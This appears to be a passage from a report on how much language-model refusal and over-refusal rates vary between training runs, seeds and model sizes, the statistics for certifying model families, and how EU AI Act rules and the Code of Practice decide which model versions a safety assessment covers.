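Chang and colleagues estimate that the pretraining run shifts a model's average compliance rate by a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and the post-training seed by about 2.1. The split is approximate. It uses the judge's uncorrected labels, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two variances includes zero. With b pretraining runs and s post-training seeds for each, the standard error of the recipe's average is:

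standard error = √(2.7²/b + 2.1²/(b × s))

Adding post-training seeds reduces only the second term, so an evaluator who uses one base model cannot get the error below about 2.7 points. The table also gives the computing time for training, based on the roughly 745 GPU-hours (hours of one graphics processor) that Chang and colleagues needed to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model and the 30 they needed to post-train it.

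| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds per run | Standard error | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 points | 775 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 | 865 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 | 1,550 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 | 2,325 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 | 2,595 |
| 12 | 1 | about 1.0 | 9,300 |

Repeating post-training is still worthwhile because it uses few resources. For a fixed budget, the error is smallest when the number of post-training seeds per run is √((745/30) × (2.1²/2.7²)), or about four. At larger scales, the best number depends on how the two resource requirements and the two variances change.

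For harmless requests, the two standard deviations are 4.1 and 1.9 points. Testing one model therefore gives an estimate of its recipe's average over-refusal rate with a standard error of 4.5 points. An evaluator would need six pretraining runs to bring this error below 2 points.

Errors of this size can reverse a comparison. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of two data recipes, ranked the two by compliance rate, and checked whether the recipes' six-model averages had the same order. The single models gave the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons. This fell to 14.8% for recipes at least 2 points apart and 0.6% for those at least 8 points apart. These figures are probably slightly too low, because each six-model average includes the single model being checked against it.

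One run may therefore be enough to show a large effect. *DACE* (2026) presents a safety training method and tests it on Qwen2.5 7B with three training seeds. The safety differences between this method and a rival one were 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds, but the differences in helpfulness on harmless requests were within the noise. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. Training the model to answer in a certain style increased stereotyped answers by 0.57, 0.66 and 1.24 points across three seeds, and only the largest increase was distinguishable from zero on its own. If two researchers had each used only one of these seeds, one could have reported an effect more than twice as large as the other's.

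The spread between training runs also depends on which property is measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied more across three seeds than across any of the data or training changes tested, while the language and length of its reasoning hardly varied. All three studies repeated only the training after pretraining, so their spreads don't include variation from pretraining.

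### Counting the runs that pass

A certificate about nearly every model can rest on a simple count. Suppose that a share q of all models from a procedure would fail a test. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a failing share of q is hard to reconcile with the result. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the failing share:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

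| Independent runs, all passing | Upper limit on the failing share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three passing runs are thus compatible with a procedure that fails more often than it succeeds. To keep the upper limit at 5%, the evaluator needs 59 runs if all of them pass and 93 if one fails. This calculation makes no assumption about how rates vary between runs.

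Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning when they simulate reactor accidents with uncertain inputs. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2003) derives formulas for the number of simulations needed to show a given level of safety with a given confidence. The industry commonly uses 59 simulations. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) reports that this approach tends to substantially overestimate the value that 95% of results stay below, so it can be too cautious.

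Repeating pretraining takes far more compute than repeating most simulations. Fifty-nine of Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs would take about 44,000 GPU-hours. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs took roughly 15,000 GPU-hours each, so 59 would take about 885,000. A developer could save money by post-training one base model 59 times, but the resulting assistants would share a single pretraining run. Testing them could put an upper limit on the share of assistants built on that base model that fail, but the upper limit for new pretraining runs would still be 95%, because all 59 count as one run.

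Fewer runs are enough if the evaluator is willing to assume more. If compliance rates follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, an evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of models lie below:

average of the n runs + 1.645 × σ × (1 + 1/√n)

With three runs and σ = 3.44, this is 8.9 points above the average of those runs. Three runs that averaged 9 points below the limit would then be enough to support a claim that would take 59 runs to support with a simple count.

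This saving depends on the assumptions. The value of σ comes from small models with one kind of safety training, and a bell curve may badly underestimate rare failures. For example, two of the 50 Pythia runs became unstable, which an evaluator who had seen only three normal runs would have had no reason to expect.

### Certificates for particular requests and attacks

A finding that every tested model refuses particular requests is harder to extend to new runs. Chang and colleagues counted the adversarial requests with which every model in a group complied at most one time in ten. For two models that share a base model, 13.9% of requests met this standard. The share was 6.1% for all six models of one recipe and 0.6% for 75 models from different pretraining runs across all 25 recipes. The shares fall partly because more models have to meet the standard, and the judge sometimes mistakes refusals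 for compliance, which lowers all the shares. Still, a developer who tested two assistants built on one base model would list more than twice as many reliably refused requests as would remain after testing models from two more pretraining runs.

The same problem affects tests that look for a model's weakest point. The researchers ranked 91 jailbreak templates, fixed texts that an attacker can wrap around any harmful request, by how successful they were against each model. The same template ranked first for both models in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some changes at the top of the ranking are noise.

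Larger differences between templates were less likely to reverse, but some still did. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons with a model from another pretraining run on the same data, and in 2.2% of comparisons with a model that shared the same base. A developer who patches the attack that works best on one model may therefore leave a sibling model open to the attack that works best on it.

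### Choosing the best run

The calculations so far assume that the tested run was chosen at random, but developers often train several versions and release the best, as Tülu 3's developers did with their fine-tuning seeds. Suppose a developer post-trains one base model with five seeds and releases the version with the lowest harmful compliance rate. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2.1 points, the lowest of the five will on average be 2.4 points below the mean. If the test is precise, the released version really is better than a typical run. But the next version trained the same way will probably be worse, by about 2.4 points on average.

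With a less precise test, part of the chosen version's apparent advantage is luck. If sampling error adds 2 points of noise, the chosen version will appear 3.4 points better than average when it is really about 1.8 points better. Retesting it with new responses gives an unbiased score for those weights, but an estimate for the procedure must also include the versions that the developer rejected.

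Selection distorts a count of passing runs even more. If half of all runs from a procedure fail, three runs will all pass only 12.5% of the time, but a developer who trains ten runs will get at least three that pass 94.5% of the time. An evaluator who sees only three successful runs can't tell whether the developer trained three or ten, so a claim about the procedure requires a record of every run, including the abandoned ones.

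Developers may also select for something else, such as the average benchmark score used for Tülu 3. If that score is unrelated to refusals, the chosen model's refusals are effectively those of a version picked at random. If more capable versions tend to comply more often, the selection makes the released model less safe than the average version. An evaluator can check this only if the developer also tests refusals in the rejected versions.

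### Why sizes are not random draws

None of these calculations applies to a family's different sizes, because a developer chooses to make a 7B, a 13B and a 70B model rather than drawing them at random from a population of sizes. If all three pass a test, the upper limit of 63% for three runs does not apply to a 30B model.

Researchers can also fit a trend to the tested sizes and use it to predict an untested one, but these predictions can be unreliable. Across Chang and colleagues' three model sizes, average compliance fell from 78% at 150 million parameters to 49% at 1 billion. A straight line through the three results, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts 19% at 7 billion parameters and −16% at 70 billion, which is impossible. A curve that keeps the rate between 0% and 100% fits about equally well and predicts 20% and 5%. The line and the curve agree fairly well near the data, but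 three sizes are too few to test whether either holds further out. In released families such as Gemma 3, unsafe answers became more common with size, so even the direction of a trend may not carry over to another family.

Another option is to test only the smallest and largest models to find the worst case. This works if the rate only rises or only falls with size, because no model in between can then be worse than both. But testers need a reason to expect that pattern, and released models don't always follow it. In Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results, for example, the middle size of Qwen2.5 refused fewer harmless prompts than either the smaller or the larger one.

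For models that already exist, testing every size is usually simpler than arguing from a trend or a worst case. Gemma 4 has only five models, and running automated tests on each takes little compute compared with training them. Trend and worst-case arguments are mainly useful for a size the developer has not yet built.

### Replacing a large Llama 2 model with a small one

Customers often replace a large model with a smaller one from the same family to save money. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether someone who trusts the large model can trust the small one in the same way. Its two proposed criteria are *attribution alignment*, which means that both models base their predictions on the same parts of the input, and *calibration similarity*, which means that both are right equally often when they are equally confident. The criteria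 measure only whether the models are alike, so two equally bad models can meet both.

The researchers fine-tuned the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, which Meta had pretrained separately on the same corpus, for two tasks. One was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other was to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. They used two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, and listed the three most important words for each model. The overlap between two lists is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Lists that share one word have an overlap of 1/5 = 0.2, and lists that share two have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5.

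| Models | Sentences, LIME | Sentences, SHAP | Questions, LIME | Questions, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 13B | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 70B and 7B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 13B and 7B | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

With LIME, two models typically shared about one of their three most important words. Random choices from an input of 25 words would give an overlap of about 0.07, so the models overlapped more than chance but were far from identical. The overlap depended heavily on the method. For the 70B and 13B models on the sentence task, it was 0.21 with LIME and 0.57 with SHAP.

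Confidence also differed between sizes, without a consistent trend. On the sentence task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.0 points for the 70B model, 5.5 for the 13B and 1.3 for the 7B. On the question task, the 70B model had the smallest gap, at 0.5 points, and the 13B the largest, at 1.7. These figures use the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence in words, the two smaller models averaged about 99% on both tasks, although the 7B model was right only 85% of the time on the sentence task. The 70B model averaged 90% on that task and was right 91% of the time.

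Rai and colleagues conclude that similar accuracy does not make two family members interchangeable. The evidence supports this for the models they tested, but it does not show that size causes the differences. They had only one pretraining run of each size, and two 7B models from different runs might also rely on different words. The models' accuracy was also not quite equal, since the 7B model made 63% more errors than the 70B on the sentence task, so some of the differences may reflect a weaker model.

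The larger limitation is that both tasks have correct answers. The study did not test refusals or moral judgments, and its models lacked the safety training given to Meta's chat versions. The researchers chose classification because LIME and SHAP need a fixed set of possible outputs. The method could perhaps be adapted to refusals, since refusing or complying is also a choice between two outputs. This would be useful because two models can refuse the same request for different reasons. If one reacts to the word "kill" and the other to a stated intention to hurt someone, they will agree on many test prompts but disagree once a user changes the wording.

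### Whether tests of the released model are enough

There is a good case for ignoring models that nobody uses. A developer usually releases one set of weights per size, and only the behavior of those weights affects users. Other pretraining runs that might have turned out worse were either never released or never done. Repeating a large run to measure how much the results vary could also take money that would be better spent on testing the released model more thoroughly.

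Many developers lack the computing budget to retrain a model several times. *SHARD* (2026), which presents another method of safety training, reports that retraining every model from several seeds would have exceeded its computing budget. The researchers instead kept the trained weights fixed and sampled five responses per prompt, which they acknowledge does not replace retraining. This sampling supports a claim about those weights, but a claim that the method makes models safer in general also depends on how much results vary between training runs.

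The opposing argument is that developers rarely leave a released model unchanged. They retrain it, update it and add smaller versions, and customers may trust each of these because the original passed its tests. Even an update that keeps the base model can change a great deal. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training, models with the old and new examples had a corrected correlation of only 0.56 on the same base model, well below the 0.81 for different pretraining runs with the same safety data. The new models complied about half as often on average (25% of requests, down from 49%), so the update was an overall improvement, but the old model's weaknesses were a poor guide to the new one's. Most of the change came from one set of prompts whose training counterparts the researchers had removed.

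Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how far updates spread beyond their purpose. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of input the update should affect. An evaluator then gives the old and new models the same inputs from outside that area and counts how often their decisions differ. On multiple-choice questions from eleven domains, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed after ordinary fine-tuning for a subject or policy were in the declared area. One medical update to a Qwen model changed 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects but raised its accuracy on them by 1.1 points, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have seen a small improvement.

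Usama and Qadir also found a way to contain most updates. During training, they penalised the new model for departing from the old one's decisions on a set of unlabelled prompts. They could then use a few hundred to a few thousand samples to certify that at most 5% of decisions outside the declared area had changed. This did not work for open-ended chat, where processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model was unchanged. Refusals are closer to multiple-choice decisions than to open-ended answers, so such a certificate may be feasible for them.

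A mathematical proof could in principle cover models that nobody has trained yet. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) defines a safe update mechanism as one that provably preserves a chosen property whatever new data it receives, so the proof would apply to every update the mechanism could produce. However, the definition is for models that predict a fixed set of classes or numbers, and a property such as "refuses harmful requests" is much harder to express mathematically.

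The practical solution is usually to test each new version before release. Chang and colleagues needed about 2 GPU-hours to generate and judge all of a model's responses, compared with about 30 to post-train it. When testing takes so little compute, a developer has little reason to infer an update's refusal rate from its predecessor's. The inference is more tempting when the tests require weeks of work by human experts, or when other organisations fine-tune the model and never test the result. A mistaken certification of the whole family would also be hardest to notice in these cases.

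## How rules and developers decide which models an assessment covers

Before a developer can reuse a safety assessment for a new version of a model, someone has to decide whether the new version still counts as the model the assessment covered. The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes this a legal question, because many of its duties apply to each model separately. The answer depends mainly on who changed the model and at what stage of training, and much less on whether the new version behaves like the old one.

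### Where a model begins in EU law

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform many tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

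The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its "large pre-training run", the main run that builds its general capabilities. The lifecycle includes everything the provider (the company that puts the model on the market under its own name) later does to the model, before and after release. A fine-tuned version or later update from the same company therefore counts as the same model. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil, compress and merge models in ways that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

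A different rule applies to other companies that modify the model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. Chang and colleagues' post-training took about 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, yet new safety examples at that stage changed the refusal profile more than a new pretraining run did. A customer who did the same post-training would stay well below the threshold.

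The amount of computation used to train a model also determines which duties apply. The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties to assess and reduce that risk. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token. Gemma 3 27B, trained on 14 trillion tokens, would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and Gemma 3 1B, trained on 2 trillion, 1.2 × 10²². By this estimate, the larger model counts as general-purpose and the smaller one does not, unless it proves exceptionally versatile, so two models with the same product name can have different legal duties. Neither reaches the threshold for systemic risk.

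### Lighter treatment for similar models

Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts prepared this code, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which came out on 10 July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk and allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

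The earlier model must first qualify as a *safe reference model* for the risk in question. It has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, has received the report.
- The company has enough information about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
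- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- After identifying the new model's risks, the company does not reasonably foresee a materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
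- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough for uncertainty, such as measurement error. Each comparison is between single versions, so a company can't compare one family's average with another's.

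A model that qualifies needs no evaluation by independent outside experts. The company also doesn't have to give such experts free access after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office, so qualifying mainly reduces outside scrutiny. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

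These conditions work better for dangerous capabilities than for refusals. The benchmarks in the second condition measure what a model can do, so a model that refuses far less often could still pass. The third condition covers tendencies and safety measures, but it refers only to known differences, and a company that hasn't compared the two models' refusals may not know of any.

The conditions also seem to allow a chain of comparisons, because a model that qualified as similar can serve as the reference for the next one. If each new model scores 1 point higher on a benchmark than the last and the company treats each increase as minor, the sixth model will score 5 points above the first. A careful company would compare every new model with the original reference.

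The chapter covers only systemic risks. Companies must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter names discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk, but over-refusal and political leanings would matter only if they contributed to a systemic risk. A finding that two models are similarly safe therefore gives little information about most of the value judgments on which models differ.

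### Four cases

Neither the guidelines nor the Code mentions random seeds or repeated runs. The table shows how the guidelines apply to four kinds of new model, all from the original provider, and separates what the text settles from what readers have to infer.

| New model | Same model in law? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, new post-training seed | Yes | Text: later development belongs to the same lifecycle |
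| New pretraining run on the same data | Probably not | Inference: the new run would start a new lifecycle |
| Smaller sibling, pretrained separately | Probably not | Inference: it has its own pretraining run |
| Smaller sibling, cut down from the larger model | Probably yes | Inference: it descends from the same run |
| Later checkpoint of the same run | Yes | Text: stages of development are not separate models |

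A company still has to test a new version of the same model made with a new post-training seed. Under the Code, it must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's tendencies. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. A new seed with the same safety data will often change the model too little to require an update, since Chang and colleagues found nearly identical refusal profiles in such pairs. But average rates can still shift by a few points, which the company can only detect by testing.

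A second pretraining run on the same data is more naturally read as starting a new model, because it is not a later development of the first run. A company could still argue that both runs produce one model, since the Commission reads "model" broadly. If the second is a new model, it could qualify as similarly safe, because its benchmark scores would probably be close to the first model's and both would have had the same safety training. The remaining obstacle is the evidence that such models refuse different requests. It is debatable whether research on models with 1 billion parameters gives a company "reasonable grounds" to expect a higher risk in a much larger one, but the required safety margin is a good reason to test the second model's refusals directly.

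Whether a smaller sibling counts as the same model as the larger one depends on how the developer made it. Mistral cut the Ministral models down from a larger model, so they arguably continue its lifecycle, although each had further training. The small Qwen3 models had their own pretraining and learned from larger models only afterwards, so they are probably separate models. If both siblings pose systemic risk, the smaller one will often meet the benchmark condition easily because it is less capable. A different post-training method, as in Qwen3, is a known difference in safety measures, and the company would have to consider whether that difference could raise the risk.

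The guidelines are clearest about later checkpoints, because the whole training run belongs to one lifecycle. Under the Code, the company also runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. A test at one stage may miss a difference that appears at the next. Lu and colleagues' models, for example, diverged only during preference optimization.

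The Commission's boundary is sensible for refusals, though it was not drawn with them in mind, because a new pretraining run changes a model's refusal profile far more than a new post-training seed does. The boundary works less well for new safety data, which can change refusals even more than a new pretraining run without creating a new model.

### Measuring whether behaviour has changed

The law could instead compare how the two versions behave. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines this option. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published this outside study, which represents its writers' views. The Commission's guidelines did not adopt the study's approach.

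Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two direct ways to compare an altered model with the original. The first compares *capability profiles*. Testers estimate each model's level in four broad areas of ability, then add up the differences:

d = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + |A₃ − B₃| + |A₄ − B₄|

A is the original model's level in each area and B is the altered model's. If one level rises by 0.2, another falls by 0.4 and the other two stay the same, the distance is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The researchers prefer this sum to the largest single difference (0.4 here) because it counts changes in every area. It also adds up over successive updates, as long as they don't reverse each other's effects. So a developer can't hide a large change by dividing it into small steps, if someone keeps comparing the latest version with the original.

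The second way compares answers to individual questions. The study suggests a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for multiple-choice tests:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models with the same average accuracy would reach. If every question has k options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, then:

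c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

For example, if there are four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.7, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. CAPA distinguishes two models that make the same mistake from two that make different ones, which a comparison of only whether their answers are right cannot do.

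CAPA can be low even when a model is compared with an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 on every question and each of the other three 0.1. Its observed agreement with the copy is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, the same as the expected agreement, so CAPA is 0. CAPA reaches 1 only if both models are certain of the same answers. Anyone who uses CAPA to detect change therefore needs to know how the original model scores against itself, just as anyone comparing refusal profiles needs to know each model's reliability.

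The measure could be adapted to refusals by treating "refuse" and "comply" as the two options and counting refusal as the correct answer to a harmful request. For two models that each comply with 30 of 100 requests, the measure would equal the correlation between their refusal profiles. Political questions have no correct answer, so they would need a different version of the formula.

Comparing capability profiles and comparing individual answers can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model is new. Two models may have the same profile but get different questions right. An altered model may also answer every question as before up to a certain difficulty but do much better at the next level, which changes its profile more than its overall agreement with the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for general-purpose models, because such models are defined by their breadth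 and no practical set of questions could represent all their uses.

That preference has a serious drawback for refusals and moral judgments, because models from two pretraining runs with equal abilities would have nearly identical capability profiles even if they refused very differently. The researchers recognize that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave its design to future work.

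Direct comparison also takes a lot of testing, so the study considers proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of fine-tuning data or compute. These are useful only if they predict changes in behaviour, and the researchers propose experiments to test this. The evidence on refusals is not encouraging, because refusals can vary between two post-training runs that differ only in their seed, and between two that use the same documents in opposite orders. The runs in each pair use the same data and compute, so these proxies would show no difference between them.

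Pacchiardi and colleagues do not say how large a change makes a model new, because they regard this as a policy and legal choice. They knew of no techniques for calculating before release how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and were "sceptical that these could be developed in the near future". Usama and Qadir's method for certifying updates does not make this prediction, because it tests the new model after training.

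### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, the effects of a change help determine whether a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must be assessed again. An AI system is the whole product, which may include a language model. A change after release is a "substantial modification" if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider must then treat the system as new and have it reassessed.

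Suppose a company replaces the large model in its recruitment software with a smaller one from the same family to save money. The replacement is a substantial modification if the company had not planned for it and it makes the software too inaccurate to comply. The smaller model's training compute and the name it shares with the larger one don't matter. For a general-purpose model, by contrast, the provider's own later changes never create a new model, whatever their effects.

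The exception for planned changes lets one certificate cover a model family to a limited extent. If a provider describes future changes in the first assessment, including those of a system that keeps learning in use, they will not count as substantial modifications. But the assessor has to judge changes that have not happened yet. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that generally no one is guaranteed to be able to anticipate how a deep-learning model will change before seeing the new data. A provider can more credibly plan for a choice between two finished models, because the assessor can test both.

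These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The wording of the definition of substantial modification did not change, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

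Under the amending law, a company that lawfully sold at least one unit before the rules apply can keep selling units of the same "type and model" without further certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption makes sense for identical copies. It is less clear for a system whose model the company has retrained with a new seed, which the law does not address, because the design documents might be identical while the weights, and some of the decisions, differ.

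The same law confirms that following a code of practice doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, though providers can still rely on a code that the authorities have found adequate. The conditions for similarly safe models could change. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance on its concepts in the meantime.

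### What the largest developers have agreed to do

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, so its safety chapter sets a common minimum for how they should treat versions and siblings. They agreed to assess a model's risks across all the versions that together create those risks. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. Their report to the AI Office must list the versions on the market, explain how their safeguards and risks differ, and compare their test scores where this helps to understand the risks.

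Testing a version without safeguards shows the most a model could do if an attacker got past its refusals. A company can reasonably apply the result to a less capable version. The test doesn't measure how often either version refuses. Measuring that requires testing the version people will use. The Code therefore also requires tests of how well safeguards work, including under attack, to the extent that the company's safety case depends on them.

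A company that treats a smaller sibling as similarly safe must still run the capability benchmarks on it, but can rely on the reference model's outside evaluation. The Code's stated reason is proportionality, meaning that companies "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to the systemic risks". That reason is easier to defend for slow expert tests than for automated tests of refusals.

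The Code does not require companies to report how much results vary between training runs. Its standards for good evaluations include large enough samples and repeated tests under different conditions, but these measure uncertainty about only a single set of weights.

Ai2 published some evidence of variation between training runs with Tülu 3 and DataDecide, but not for refusals. A commercial developer could report such variation to the AI Office without the public learning of it. Companies publish only summaries of their reports, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. They need not publish even a summary for a similarly safe model, so outsiders may learn least about the models whose safety case depends most on comparison with another model.

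### Weights, families or the training process

An assessor can certify each set of weights, the whole family, or the process that produces the family. Certifying each set of weights requires the fewest assumptions, because testing each one directly detects differences whether they come from a random seed, a new data mixture or a smaller network.

Automated tests take little compute, so the main difficulty is the time expert tests take. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A company that spent 20 days on each of the four specified risks for each of five models would need 400 team-days, although later tests could reuse much of the preparation. Testing every new version this thoroughly could delay safety fixes as well as new features.

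Certifying a family makes most sense when the riskiest member is easy to identify. If experts find that the most capable model cannot help someone make a nerve agent even without safeguards, a sibling that scores lower on the relevant benchmarks probably can't either. Differences in refusals then matter little for that risk, because even a model that complied would not give an attacker useful help. Testing only the strongest model also gives experts more time to do it well.

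Once the strongest model can give dangerous help, the argument no longer covers the other models in its family. A smaller model may still be capable enough to give that help and have weaker refusals, which would make it more dangerous than the strongest model. For moral judgments or stereotypes, the argument can't even begin to support certifying a whole family, because there is no scale on which the largest model is known to be the worst case.

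An assessor who certifies the training process can keep up with frequent updates. The assessor would examine the training data, the safety training and the rules for choosing which run to release, then test a few versions picked at random. An assessor who sees every run, including those the company rejected, can also tell whether the released version was typical or the best of many. Some safeguards are shared across models. The Commission notes that providers may be able to develop certain risk measures once and apply them to all their models, and an input filter covering a whole product line is a plausible example.

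The weakness of this approach is that the same process can produce models that refuse different requests. Spot checks can detect frequent failures, but a handful of them cannot show that failures are rare. Even 59 passing runs would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. Assessors can reduce the problem by running automated tests on every version and limiting spot checks to the slow expert tests. If a version's refusals differ clearly from those of its predecessors, experts can test it before release.
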